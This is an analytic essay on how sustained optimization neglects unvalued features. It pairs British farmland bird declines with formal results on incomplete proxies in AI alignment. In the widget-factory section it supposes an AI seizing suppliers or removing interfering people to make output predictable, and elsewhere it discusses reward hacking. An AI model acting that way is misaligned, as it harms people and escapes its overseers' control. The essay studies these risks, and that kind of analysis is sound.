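# What sustained optimization does to the features it does not value

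## What does it mean for a feature to be unvalued?

To optimize a system is to change it repeatedly so that some chosen quantity rises. A plant breeder does this by keeping seed from the heaviest ears each year, and a training algorithm does it by adjusting an AI model until it earns a higher score. Such processes usually change other things as well. On British farmland, one bird species declined and a related one increased while farmers pursued larger harvests. The turtle dove declined by 99% between 1967 and 2024, according to *Turtle Dove*, a species profile from the British Trust for Ornithology (BTO). The woodpigeon increased by 158% between 1967 and 2023, according to the BTO's *Woodpigeon*. Farmers were aiming at neither result, and they would probably have preferred fewer woodpigeons, which, according to The Independent's *Nature Notes*, do immense damage to crops.

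The most likely explanation is what each bird eats. Turtle doves feed on the seeds of wild plants that grow among crops, and herbicides kill those plants. A four-year field study in East Anglia found that pairs now stop breeding earlier in the season than in the 1960s. They make fewer nesting attempts and raise fewer young, although each attempt succeeds about as often as before. Woodpigeons, unlike other seed-eating birds, can live through the winter on green leaves, which young cereals and oilseed rape now provide. The explanations for both birds have gaps. BTO notes that nobody has directly tested the link between herbicides and the shorter breeding season. Hunters in southern Europe also shoot an estimated two to four million turtle doves a year, and how many of these are British is unclear.

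Both diets result from intensification, which means raising output per hectare through fertilizer, pesticides, machinery, improved crop varieties and simpler landscapes. Defra's *Wild bird populations in the UK and England, 1970 to 2024* (2025), the yearly statistics of the British environment department, lists the changes that mattered most to birds from the 1950s and 1960s onward. Mixed farms, with crops and livestock side by side, became rarer. Farmers switched from sowing cereals in spring to sowing them in autumn, which gives the plants a longer growing season but removes the winter stubble where birds found spilt grain and weed seed. They cut grass green for silage, a fermented fodder, instead of letting it grow on for hay. They also applied more fertilizer and pesticide and removed hedgerows. Defra dates the fastest change to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when many farmland birds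 also declined fastest.

### The basic terms

An optimizer is any process that repeatedly changes a system so that some quantity, called the target, rises. It can be a breeder, a market of competing farmers or a training algorithm, and it need not have a mind or intentions. The target might be grain yield or reward, the numerical score used in AI training. An unvalued feature is a property of the system that is not part of the target, whether or not anyone cares about it. Optimization pressure is how strongly and for how long the optimizer pushes the target up. A national breeding programme that runs for fifty years applies far more pressure than a gardener who saves seed for two summers.

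A proxy is a simplified target used in place of everything its designer cares about. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives test scores as a proxy for education and step counts as a proxy for health. He distinguishes several ways a proxy can be simpler than what it stands for. It can include only some of the features that matter, which he calls a subset proxy. It can include all of them but combine them crudely, as when someone adds up two goods without knowing how much weight each deserves. Or it can track something else entirely, in the hope that it correlates with what matters. Crude weights leave no feature unvalued in the sense used here, since every feature still counts for something. Yield, as a measure of how well a country uses its land, is a subset proxy that gives no weight to turtle doves.

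The floor of a feature is the lowest value it can take. The floor for a bird population is zero, but a farm's bank balance can keep falling past zero. The floor limits how much harm neglect can do, which is why formal models of the problem specify one for every feature.

### Ignored by whom?

A feature is unvalued, in the sense used here, when the optimizer's target contains no term for it. People may still miss the feature if it is lost, and it may still affect the target. A harvest figure doesn't count woodpigeons, for example, but woodpigeons eat the crop, so a farmer who cares only about the harvest still has a reason to shoot them.

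*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives a standard example from AI research, in which a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment can amount to indifference towards the rest. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) adds that an agent's internal description of the world may include only the features relevant to its task. Such a robot has no record of the vase, so a penalty for breaking vases would have no effect until somebody gave the robot a way to detect them.

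People ignore features too. Nobody minds how the pebbles lie in a wheat field, and nothing of value is lost if ploughing rearranges them. But people can be wrong about which features don't matter. Weed seeds in a stubble field might seem unimportant to someone who doesn't know that turtle doves eat them.

The trouble comes from features that people value but the target omits. Turtle doves are an example, because the price a farmer gets for wheat does not reflect people's concern for them. Defra describes birds as having huge cultural importance, and British law obliges the government to protect them. *Bird populations take a nose dive* (Beament, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Office for Environmental Protection, the official watchdog, found that the environment secretary and the conservation agency Natural England were failing in those duties.

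Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, say that designers may leave out things they value because of error, difficulty of measurement or the cost of engineering. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put revenue and engagement quality into the proxy and omit the other two. Every feature in the paper's model is, by assumption, something people want more of, so its conclusions about omitted features apply only to features people value. Neth uses a broader version, in which some features may have no value of their own.

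People also disagree about what is worth having. *Be Considerate* (2021) observes that an effect may be good for one agent and bad for another, and treats avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, the harms that a decision imposes on others. A flock of woodpigeons is a loss to the grower whose oilseed rape it strips, and perhaps a pleasure to a neighbour who feeds birds. The grower's target either includes the flock or doesn't, but people can disagree about whether the flock's growth is a harm.

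### Three possible fates

Optimization can preserve an unvalued feature, destroy it or produce it in bulk.

Some features survive because they have nothing to do with the target, so changes made for the target's sake don't affect them. Others, called supporting features, survive because they help produce the target, as pollinating insects help produce a crop. They are protected only as long as they are useful. *The Darwinian honeymoon*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of chickens. For most of history, farmers let chickens range freely because crowding spread disease and the birds needed sunlight. Once antibiotics and vaccines made crowding workable and vitamin D in the feed replaced sunlight, farmers moved the birds into dense confinement, which was cheaper. The essay generously describes the chickens' earlier lives as normal and happy, but its argument depends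 only on their having had access to the open air.

Destruction is easiest to understand where a feature competes with the target for something scarce, as a hedge does when it stands on land that could grow wheat. The turtle dove's decline is less direct, because no farmer gains anything from having fewer doves. Weeds compete with the crop, herbicide kills the weeds, and the doves lose their food. A Dutch team used a literature search and a population model to study the decline, and identified the number of clutches and the survival of young birds as the two key factors, according to a summary published by the British Ornithologists' Union. The summary connects the fall in clutches with the loss of hedges and weeds. The doves' decline would be hard to predict by asking which features compete with the crop.

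A by-product is an unvalued feature that increases because the activity serving the target also produces it. Woodpigeon numbers are an example. Farmers grew oilseed rape to sell, and fieldwork in Cambridgeshire found that the area of rape determined how many woodpigeons spent the winter there. The BTO also reports evidence that winter food no longer limits the population.

We can't tell from these fates whether a change is good or bad. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests that we should expect side effects to be bad on average, because the present state of the world may already reflect what people prefer, so disturbing it tends to make things worse. This argument is persuasive for a vase, which somebody bought and put on a table, but less so for farmland. People planted and kept the hedges, but the weeds that fed the doves were there only because farmers had lacked the means to get rid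 of them.

### Russell's claim about extremes

The computer scientist Stuart Russell contributed *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) to a discussion in the online magazine Edge of Jaron Lanier's talk *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014). Russell considers a system that optimizes a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. Such a system, he writes, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. He compares the result to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

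If a small change in an omitted variable raises the target slightly, the optimizer makes the change, because the target doesn't penalize it. The optimizer keeps changing the variable until it reaches a limit or further changes no longer raise the target. *Edge instantiation*, an article on AI alignment, illustrates this with an instruction to maximize the number of smiling faces, which doesn't mention their size. Smaller faces leave room for more of them, so the highest-scoring solution makes each face as tiny as possible.

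Russell wrote "often", and later writers have looked for exceptions. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an Alignment Forum post, grants that his claim is likely to hold when an optimizer drives its target to unusual values, but suggests that it might not when the target only has to reach a plausible value. A farmer content to match last year's harvest has less reason to remove a hedge than one who wants a record harvest. *AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that extreme values are likely only if the environment is perfectly known, which it never is in reality.

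British farmland gives that second objection mixed support. Farmers have never known their environment perfectly, yet turtle dove numbers have fallen close to zero. Uncertainty may make an optimizer careful about its own target, but gives it no reason to be careful about doves. The woodpigeon fits the word "extreme" less well, since its numbers rose until about 2010 and have been stable since. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have proved a version of Russell's claim under stated assumptions, which may not describe a farm.

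### Farming as evidence, and its limits

Two birds are too few to show what optimizers do in general. Farming as a whole provides a much larger record, and an unusual one. The target has been fairly stable, since farmers have wanted more produce from each hectare for generations. National bird counts go back to the 1960s, and the people who do the counting are mostly not farmers. The Breeding Bird Survey, which began in 1994, relies on volunteers who sample around 4,000 sites a year, according to *Population trends for breeding birds in the UK, to 2024* (2025), a release from JNCC, the government's nature conservation adviser. Using separate counters matters because if farmers earned money according to their own dove counts, the count would become a target too, and some of them would find ways to raise it without any more doves.

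However, the record is heavily biased towards features that people value and contains little about those that everyone ignored. Volunteers count birds because they like them, whereas a soil fungus that nobody measured in 1967 has no baseline to compare with its present level. Defra itself warns against inferring the state of other wildlife from birds alone.

Farming also involves many actors, so calling it an optimizer is an approximation. Thousands of businesses respond to the same prices with different soils, debts and habits, and one farmer may keep a hedge that another would remove. These differences leave refuges that a single coordinated optimizer might not. Yield is also only part of the target, because farmers need profit, which for decades has included subsidies. 10,000 Birds' *Species spotlight wood pigeon Columba palumbus*, a birdwatching blog post with limited authority on farm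 policy, attributes the spread of oilseed rape to payments available after Britain joined the Common Market in 1973. If that is right, the woodpigeon's success is partly a result of subsidy policy.

Finally, many farmers care about wildlife. Over 1,200 took part in the 2026 Big Farmland Bird Count and recorded 275,024 birds (FarmingUK, *Over 1,200 farmers take part in 2026 Big Farmland Bird Count*, 2026). These volunteers are a small share of farmers, but Defra says that most farmers take some positive steps for birds, and public schemes pay for winter stubble, seed-bearing plants and uncropped field margins. Birds are therefore partly included in what is being optimized for, and an indifferent optimizer with the same machinery and chemicals would probably have left fewer of them. Even with this help, *Britain's wild bird populations are falling* (Hughes, 2026) reports that UK farmland bird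 numbers fell by 12% in the five years after 2020, according to the latest official figures.

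## Does optimizing some features drive the rest to extremes?

Farmers differ, subsidies change, and some people plant seed for birds, so we can't tell from the countryside alone whether neglect pushes a feature to an extreme. A mathematical model can show which assumptions would produce that result. Economists already had such models, because employers can often measure only part of what they want from their staff. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) cites a 1991 example from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may then work better than a bonus, even though the bonus rewards something parents want.

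Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell adapted this problem to AI, with a designer in place of the school and a robot in place of the teachers.

### A model in which every feature competes

In the model, the state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature the designer cares about. The designer's utility, a single number for how good a state is, increases whenever any feature increases. Each feature has a minimum value. A cost function represents limited money, space or attention. The cost of a state also increases whenever any feature increases, and the robot can reach only states whose cost is zero or less.

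The designer gives the robot a proxy that covers some but not all of the features. The proxy increases with each feature it covers and does not depend on the others. The robot then changes the world step by step, staying within the possible states, and the proxy approaches the highest value it can take. The utility, cost and proxy functions are all continuous, meaning they have no sudden jumps.

By Theorem 1, if this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its floor in that state. To see why, suppose an omitted feature, such as community well-being, were above its floor in the final state. The robot could then lower well-being slightly, which would bring the cost below zero because the cost rises and falls with every feature. Since the cost has no jumps, the robot could also raise a feature that the proxy covers, such as advertising revenue, by some small amount and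 still be in a possible state. Lowering well-being leaves the proxy unchanged and raising revenue increases it, so this new state would score higher than the final one. But the final state already has the highest possible score, so well-being must be at its floor.

This argument does not depend on the designer's utility, so, as Neth points out, the theorem also covers a proxy that is only correlated with what matters. The correlation may hold in ordinary conditions but break down once an optimizer starts moving resources from what matters to the proxy.

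The theorem also concerns only the final state, which the robot may reach by any route and at any speed. Neth quotes Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, but he thinks it would be foolish to count on dying before a proxy fails.

### How much is lost

How much utility is lost when a feature falls to its minimum depends on the numbers. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommendation example, utility is the sum of revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being. Because user attention and screen space are limited, the squares of these four features can add up to at most 100.

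The best possible state has 5 of each feature, since four times 25 is 100, and its total is 20. Suppose the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality, and every floor is zero. Diversity and well-being fall to zero, and the whole budget goes to the other two features, which each rise to the square root of 50, about 7.07. The total drops from 20 to about 14.1, so the designers lose almost a third of what they care about. But the proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, so anyone who watched only the proxy would think the system had improved.

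The loss shrinks as the proxy includes more features. A proxy that adds up three of the features ends with a total of 17.3, compared with 10 for a proxy with only one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated the two-feature case from a starting point with plenty of diversity and well-being. Utility rose at first, because revenue was scarce and gaining more of it outweighed small losses in other features. Utility then levelled off and fell, whichever two features they put into the proxy.

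If diversity and well-being could not fall below 3, the final total would be about 18.8 instead of 14.1. A system that started with 3 of everything, for a total of 12, would end with a higher total even if both fell to zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which the harm has no limit. When it holds, then for any level of utility, however low, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to that level or below it, provided that the floor of an omitted feature is low enough. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a compact set, meaning one that includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. Anyone who keeps pushing the world in one direction must then eventually reach a state that is infeasible or has utility below the chosen level.

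To see why this leads to unlimited harm, consider all the feasible states that are at least as good as the chosen level. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can still lower an omitted feature and use the freed resources to raise the proxy score, as long as the floor allows it. Some feasible state outside the set therefore scores higher than every state inside it, so the robot ends up below the chosen level.

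Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the condition, given some technical assumptions. For each feature, they divide the utility gained from a small increase by the resources the increase uses. If this ratio shrinks towards zero as the feature grows, trades that were worthwhile at the start eventually become bad ones. Most things people want seem to have diminishing returns of this kind.

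### Neth's objections

Neth accepts the first theorem but doubts that the second explains why proxies fail. He uses an example with two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Utility is *x* + *y*, neither feature can fall below zero, and a state is possible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. Utility is highest, at about 6.64, when both features are about 3.32. Because beauty is hard to measure, the proxy is happiness alone. The optimizer lowers beauty to zero, which leaves 19 for 2ˣ, and happiness rises to about 4.25.

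Whether this is a loss depends on the starting point. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if we start from (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if we start from (2, 2). The example satisfies the compactness condition in both cases, so compactness can't explain why one outcome is bad and the other mildly good. Neth writes that "the lower bound rescues us." The theorem guarantees harm only if the floors are low, which they might not be.

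In the example, only the floor on beauty stops the optimizer from reducing it further. If beauty could fall to −10, the optimizer would take it there, raising happiness from 4.25 to only 4.32 while utility dropped to about −5.7. It would give up ten units of beauty for less than a tenth of a unit of happiness because its target gives beauty no weight.

Neth also objects that the compactness condition rules out reasonable utility functions, namely all those that are bounded below. If utility has a lower bound, every state is at or above it, so the condition requires the set of all states within the resource limit to be compact. That set isn't compact, because the condition ignores any minimum values for the features and the set therefore extends downwards forever. Neth illustrates this by compressing the utility function of his example into the range from 0 to 1 while preserving the order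 of preference. The optimizer does exactly what it did before, and people like the result no better, but the theorem no longer applies.

He proposes two other conditions. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds if at least one omitted feature is above its floor in every possible state with the highest utility. Fully optimizing the proxy puts all the omitted features at their floors (Theorem 1), so under Minimal Balance it never reaches a state with the highest utility. This claim is modest, because in the happiness example it holds from either starting point, even though optimization from one of them ends in an improvement.

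Actual Balance is a stronger condition, requiring some omitted feature that is above its floor today and whose complete loss would make things worse than they are today, whatever else improved. If it holds, fully optimizing the proxy must leave people worse off than if they had done nothing. The condition holds when starting from (3, 3), because no possible state without beauty has a utility above 4.25, but it fails when starting from (2, 2). Both of Neth's conditions depend only on how people rank states, so it doesn't matter whether utility has a lower limit.

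Actual Balance is a better explanation than compactness, and it makes clear what people would have to disagree about. The condition is hard to deny for clean drinking water, since no amount of anything else makes up for having none. For turtle doves, someone who cares a lot about cheap bread might deny it. Sometimes a feature should be at its minimum. In another of Neth's examples, the two features can add up to at most 5, the proxy is *y*, and utility is *x* + 2*y*. Giving up a unit of *x* allows one more unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much, so maximizing the proxy also maximizes utility.

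### Targets that include everything

A designer might respond by giving every feature at least some weight. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) model an AI agent driven partly by its score and partly by the designer's real goals. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several kinds of quality, only some of which its evaluators measure. They prove that the unmeasured qualities never get more effort than the designer would choose, and usually get less. But every quality still gets some effort if the first bit of effort on each is productive enough.

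How much effort an unmeasured quality gets depends on how much weight the agent gives the score relative to the designer's goals. If two equally important qualities each grow with the square root of the effort spent on them, and the evaluators measure only one, the designer would split the effort evenly. An agent driven half by the score and half by the designer's goals gives the unmeasured quality 20% of its effort. If the score accounts for nine tenths of the mixture, the share is about 1%. This doesn't conflict with Theorem 1, because the agent's real target includes the unmeasured quality. A little concern for that quality prevents total neglect, but it may still get very little effort.

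Even a target that covers every feature can fail if the weights are wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study "tradeoff proxies", which increase with every feature that people value but may weight the features differently than people do. They show that when the range of possible states is bounded, every state on the Pareto frontier, where no feature can be increased without decreasing another, scores highest under some tradeoff proxy. The worst state on the frontier therefore determines how much harm optimizing such a proxy can do.

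They illustrate this with an AI agent that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant. Its training has made it value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on each. Cheaper ingredients let it serve more meals but leave customers less satisfied. One possible proxy for the tradeoff between the two is highest when the agent sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible.

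In Neth's example, optimizing a proxy that weighs happiness ten times as heavily as beauty leaves beauty at about 0.86 and utility at 5.05. If the proxy weighs happiness nineteen or more times as heavily, beauty falls to zero, just as if the designer had left it out. Including a feature in the proxy therefore protects it only if its weight is large enough.

Cross and colleagues note that their theorems prove that bad proxies exist, not that they are likely. This distinction matters most in another of their models, where the proxy must match human values closely almost everywhere. However close the required match, a catastrophic proxy still exists. They construct one by copying the true values and adding a narrow spike at the worst state, which a powerful optimizer then selects. They acknowledge that this isn't a natural function for training to produce, and they expect most natural proxies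 that meet a strict matching requirement to be well aligned. Estimating the danger therefore requires knowing which proxies training tends to produce.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) comes closer to addressing how likely catastrophe is. Its model puts no limit on resources, but the designer can convey only so many bits about what people want before the agent starts work. The paper compares an untrained robot that moves at random, which will fall over and do little harm, with a superintelligent robot that pursues a random objective, which might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. An objective counts as catastrophic if the agent pursuing it performs worse than a threshold somewhere between the performance of these two robots.

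They prove that an objective which stays above the threshold must contain at least *D* / *p* bits of information about people's preferences. Here *p* is a capable agent's best chance of bringing about any single outcome it aims for, averaged over the environments it might face. *D* measures the gap between acceptable performance and the performance of a random objective, and it grows as the random objective's performance approaches zero. *D* is divided by *p* because, if most outcomes turn out to be unattainable, the designer has to identify many acceptable ones before the agent finds one it can reach.

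Marklund and colleagues conclude that the designer would need a prohibitive amount of information, but their formula also allows for modest amounts. If acceptable performance is 0.5 on a scale with a maximum of 1, a random objective achieves 0.001, and *p* is one in a million, the designer needs at least about four million bits. That is half a megabyte, which is tiny compared with AI training data. But for an AI agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem doesn't establish which numbers are realistic.

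The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. People's preferences are more regular, since anyone who objects to one blackout will object to the next. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which similar outcomes share the same value, and argue that the requirement would probably remain large. They leave more realistic kinds of generalization to later work, and the disagreement seems to me to be about these.

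### Modest targets

The discussion so far has assumed an optimizer that maximizes something. The Alignment Forum post that suggested a modest target might be safer also gives an argument against relying on one.

Imagine an AI that runs a factory and scores best when it makes exactly 15 widgets. Its score is −(*w* − 15)², where *w* is the number of widgets. If output is uncertain, the expected score has two parts:

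expected score = −(variance of *w*) − (average of *w* − 15)²

The variance measures how much output fluctuates around its average. A plan that produces 12 or 18 widgets with equal probability averages the target of 15 but has an expected score of −9, while a plan that always produces 14 scores −1. The AI therefore has a reason to make its output more predictable, and it could do so by building spare capacity, taking control of its suppliers or removing people who might interfere. A factory with almost no variance in its output would be unusual, even though 15 widgets is an ordinary number. Similarly, a farmer who must match last year's harvest exactly every year may spray against pests that never arrive.

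How far an optimizer would go depends on what else its target includes. In the factory, perfect predictability would score at most 9 points more than the first plan, so even a small penalty for expense could outweigh the gain from extreme measures. Without that penalty, the AI would take those measures to gain the last hundredth of a point.

### Four cases: the report's own working

Theorem 1 depends on the assumption that every feature uses up resources. This rules out a feature that saves the others at least as much as it uses, as pollinators do in an orchard or good health does in a workforce. The robot may still be able to improve every feature at once if it starts with resources to spare.

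Economists have long allowed that effort on one task can make additional effort on another harder or easier. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) summarizes the distinction, calling the tasks substitutes in the first case and complements in the second. Wang and Huang note that an unmeasured quality can "free-ride" on a measured one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. They add that this reduces the neglect of unmeasured qualities but doesn't eliminate it, as long as some of them are imperfectly correlated with the measured ones.

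The following derivation drops the assumption that features always compete. For each level of an unvalued feature, we find the highest target value the optimizer could reach while keeping the feature at that level. We then examine how this value changes as the feature increases.

If the best achievable value of the target always falls as a feature increases, the feature competes with the target, and the optimizer reduces the feature to its minimum. Theorem 1 covers this case. Turtle doves are an example, because keeping them means keeping weeds.

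If the best value stays the same, the feature is neutral, and optimization does not determine it. The feature may stay where it was, as the colour of a farm gate might, or it may drift as the optimizer changes other things, with nothing in the target to bring it back.

Sometimes, as a feature increases, the best achievable value of the target rises to a peak and then falls, because the feature helps to produce the target. The optimizer keeps such a feature at the level where the target peaks, but people who value the feature for other reasons may want a different level.

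A by-product also increases with the best value but does nothing to raise it. If an outsider removed a feature and changed nothing else, the target would suffer if that feature was a supporting one, but not if it was a by-product. An optimizer will still leave a by-product in place if removing it takes any effort or resources, unless the by-product also damages the target, as woodpigeons do.

A feature that is neutral under weak optimization can start to compete with the target as optimization pressure increases. The colour of the gate is neutral to a farmer who never thinks about paint, but an optimizer that cuts every expense will stop repainting the gate, which will eventually go bare. Anything that takes up space, energy or attention competes with the target at least slightly, so fewer features should be neutral for stronger optimizers. This makes Theorem 1 more relevant to very powerful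 optimizers than to ordinary farmers.

A small farm model shows how the cases fit together. A farmer has 100 hectares, of which *h* are hedge and the rest are wheat. The hedges shelter insects that eat crop pests, so each hectare of hedge raises the yield of every wheat field by a fraction *k*. Without hedges, a hectare yields 10 tonnes. The total harvest in tonnes is

10 × (100 − *h*) × (1 + *kh*)

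Adding a little more hedge takes away wheat land, which reduces the harvest by 10(1 + *kh*) tonnes per hectare of hedge added. It also improves the yield of the remaining wheat, which increases the harvest by 10*k*(100 − *h*) tonnes per hectare added. The two effects balance when *h* = 50 − 1/(2*k*). If that value is negative, the best choice is no hedge.

With *k* = 0.02, the farmer keeps 25 hectares of hedge and harvests 1,125 tonnes, compared with 1,000 tonnes without any hedge. If a disease killed the hedge plants, the remaining 75 hectares would yield only 750 tonnes. The hedge is a supporting feature here, but the farmer would still remove 15 hectares of it from a farm that started with 40. Keeping all 40 for the sake of birds would reduce the harvest by 45 tonnes a year.

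With *k* = 0.005, the farmer keeps no hedge. The insects still help, but not enough to justify the land they need. The first hectare of hedge is worth having only if *k* is greater than 0.01. A feature therefore survives only if it is more useful than whatever could take its place.

Fertilizer runoff is a by-product of growing wheat. If each hectare of wheat loses 20 kg of fertilizer to the nearest stream, the farm with hedges loses 1,500 kg and the farm without them loses 2,000 kg. Catching all of it in a ditch would not change the harvest, so the farmer has no reason to pay for one.

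Suppose that *k* is 0.02 and a company starts selling an insecticide that controls pests just as well as the 25 hectares of hedge did. Every wheat field that gets the spray yields 15 tonnes, with or without a hedge nearby. The hedge then adds nothing to the yield but still takes up land, so the farmer removes it. If spraying a hectare costs as much as one tonne of wheat, the outcomes compare as follows.

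| Farm | Hedge kept | Harvest, after paying for spray | Runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful hedge (*k* = 0.02) | 25 ha | 1,125 t | 1,500 kg |
| Less useful hedge (*k* = 0.005) | 0 ha | 1,000 t | 2,000 kg |
| Useful hedge, but spray available | 0 ha | 1,400 t | 2,000 kg |

The hedge controls pests as well as it did before, but the farmer removes it because the spray does the same job without using land. Antibiotics and vitamin D similarly removed the farmer's reason for letting chickens outdoors. The spray remains the better choice as long as it costs less than 3.75 tonnes of crop per hectare, which is nearly a quarter of the sprayed crop.

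## Which wild species survive intensive farming?

A farmer who swaps a hedge for a spray, as in the model above, may not know which birds nested in the hedge, but volunteers in Britain have counted farmland birds since the 1960s. Defra combines the counts for 19 species into a farmland bird index, which was 62% lower in 2024 than in 1970. A newer edition, Defra's *Wild bird populations in the UK and England, 1970 to 2025* (2026), adds another year of counts, and Hughes reports that the fall since 1970 has reached 63%.

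Twelve of the 19 species are specialists, which live only on farmland or depend heavily on it. The other seven are generalists, which also use other habitats. By 2024, specialist populations had fallen by 75% and generalist populations by 24%. Five specialists declined by more than 80%: the turtle dove, tree sparrow, grey partridge, corn bunting and starling. Two other specialists, the stock dove and goldfinch, more than doubled, as did two generalists, the woodpigeon and jackdaw.

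Of the 19 species, twelve declined, four more than doubled, and three did neither. Dependence on farmland makes a decline more likely but not certain. Farming also did not cause every loss. Greenfinch numbers have fallen by 66%, and Defra attributes their rapid decline since 2005 to the disease trichomoniasis.

### What the index counts

The index gives every species equal weight, however common it is, according to JNCC's *Birds of the wider countryside and at sea* (2025). Each species starts at 100, and the index for a later year is the geometric mean of the 19 species' values (the nineteenth root of their product). A halving in one species' numbers therefore cancels out a doubling in another's.

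A bird index based on a geometric mean can fall while the total number of birds rises. Since 1967, the turtle dove's index has fallen from 100 to about 1, and the woodpigeon's has risen from 100 to about 258. An index combining the two would have fallen by 84%, to about 16, the square root of 1 × 258. But a district that began with a hundred of each bird and followed the national trends would now have about 259 birds instead of 200. A 62% fall in the farmland bird index therefore doesn't mean that farmland has 62% fewer birds.

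*Think tank disputes government data on farmland bird decline*, in Farmers Weekly, describes a dispute that is partly about which species to count. Science for Sustainable Agriculture, a think tank, calls the government's list of 19 species "limited and highly selective". It drew up its own list of 64, including carrion crows, red kites and chaffinches, and estimated that songbird numbers rose from 70.3 million in 1997 to 71.3 million in 2024. It also distrusts the government's reliance on environmental charities, which it accuses of thriving on bad news. The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a charity that helps to produce the government's index, did not defend the choice of species, but replied that yellowhammers, turtle doves and lapwings have been declining steeply for 50 years.

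Both sets of figures could be right. The think tank's figures start in 1997, and JNCC dates the worst declines to between the mid-1970s and the early 1990s, so most of the damage came before the think tank's first count. A total also depends mostly on the most common birds. If crows and woodpigeons replaced partridges and buntings one for one, the total would not change. The think tank is right that a different list of species would give a different percentage, and that the index doesn't measure how many birds live on farms. But a total is the wrong measure of which species survive. Anyone who designs a penalty for an AI's side effects faces the same choice between a total and an index.

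### How a change of method reaches a bird

Defra mostly blames the changes in farming described earlier, which took away food and nest sites. These changes affected different birds at different times of year.

Autumn sowing left sparrows, finches and buntings short of seed in winter, because young crops replaced the stubble where they had fed. Woodpigeons benefited because they can eat the crops' green leaves, which are little use to a corn bunting.

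The switch from hay to silage affected meadow plants and birds in early summer. Farmers usually cut hay once, fairly late, after many meadow plants have set seed. They cut silage earlier and more often, so fewer plants set seed, and ground-nesting birds may not have time to raise a brood between cuts. Hedge removal took away nest sites, and Defra notes that it also hurt many woodland birds with large populations on farms.

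Insects matter in the breeding season even to many birds that eat seeds for the rest of the year. Invertebrates are an especially important food then for 143 of the 170 common species studied in *Farmland practices are driving bird population decline across Europe* (Rigal, Dakos and colleagues, 2023). Insecticides kill the insects, and herbicides kill the weeds that many of them live on.

In an experiment described in *Pesticide Use on Cereals and the Survival of Grey Partridge Chicks* (1985), Michael Rands left the outer few metres of some English cereal fields unsprayed and compared them with fields that farmers sprayed to the edge. Grey partridges raised larger broods where the edges were unsprayed. Because Rands chose which edges to leave unsprayed, this is better evidence than anyone has for the turtle dove.

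Some pesticides kill birds outright. Mineau and Whiteside (2013), in *Pesticide Acute Toxicity Is a Better Correlate of U.S. Grassland Bird Declines*, compared American states between 1980 and 2003. For each state, they used earlier field studies involving searches for carcasses to estimate the share of farmland where insecticides were likely to kill birds. They then tested how well this share and five other measures (the share of farmland under crops, herbicide use, insecticide use and the loss of two kinds of pasture) predicted the number of grassland species that were rising or falling.

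Lethal risk was the best single predictor, with 3.9 times as much support as the loss of cropped pasture, which ranked third. Insecticide use ranked second, but it correlated so closely with lethal risk (0.94) that the two can hardly be separated in the data. When Mineau and Whiteside combined all the measures, the loss of cropped pasture scored slightly higher than lethal risk, although they suspect this was because the score for insecticides was divided between two measures.

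A comparison of states can't prove that poison caused the declines, but the poisoning is well documented. Mineau estimated from industry field studies that the use of one insecticide, carbofuran, against a single maize pest killed 17 to 91 million songbirds a year in the Midwest at its peak. The birds were not competing with the maize. Manufacturers later withdrew many of the most toxic products, largely because of the danger to people, and the risk to birds was already falling in the second half of the study period.

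BTO's *Wild Bird Indicators for the UK* (2025) suggests that some birds cope better with intensive farming because they exploit new crops and food sources. It also attributes some recent recoveries to schemes that pay farmers to help wildlife. Corn bunting numbers rose by 17% in the latest five years for which Defra gives species figures, but they are still more than 80% below their 1970 level.

### The European evidence

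Rigal and colleagues combined surveys from 28 European countries, in which skilled volunteers counted birds at more than 20,000 sites. Of the 170 species they studied, 115 had records long enough to cover 1980 to 2016. The abundance of those species fell by 25.4% overall. Farmland birds declined by 56.8% and woodland birds by 17.7%.

To look for causes, they compared the bird records with four pressures: high-input farming, forest cover, urban land and temperature. High-input farms are those that spend more per hectare on pesticides and fertilizers than about two thirds of farms, which in 2020 meant more than €560.

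The first analysis covered 141 species in 14 countries between 1996 and 2016. It tested whether birds did worse in countries where a pressure was already high, or where it was growing. High-input farming had a coefficient of −0.037 for both its level and its growth, the most negative of any pressure. The growth of urban land had a coefficient of −0.036, and the margins of error are much larger than that difference. Farming ranks first mainly because its level matters as well as its growth.

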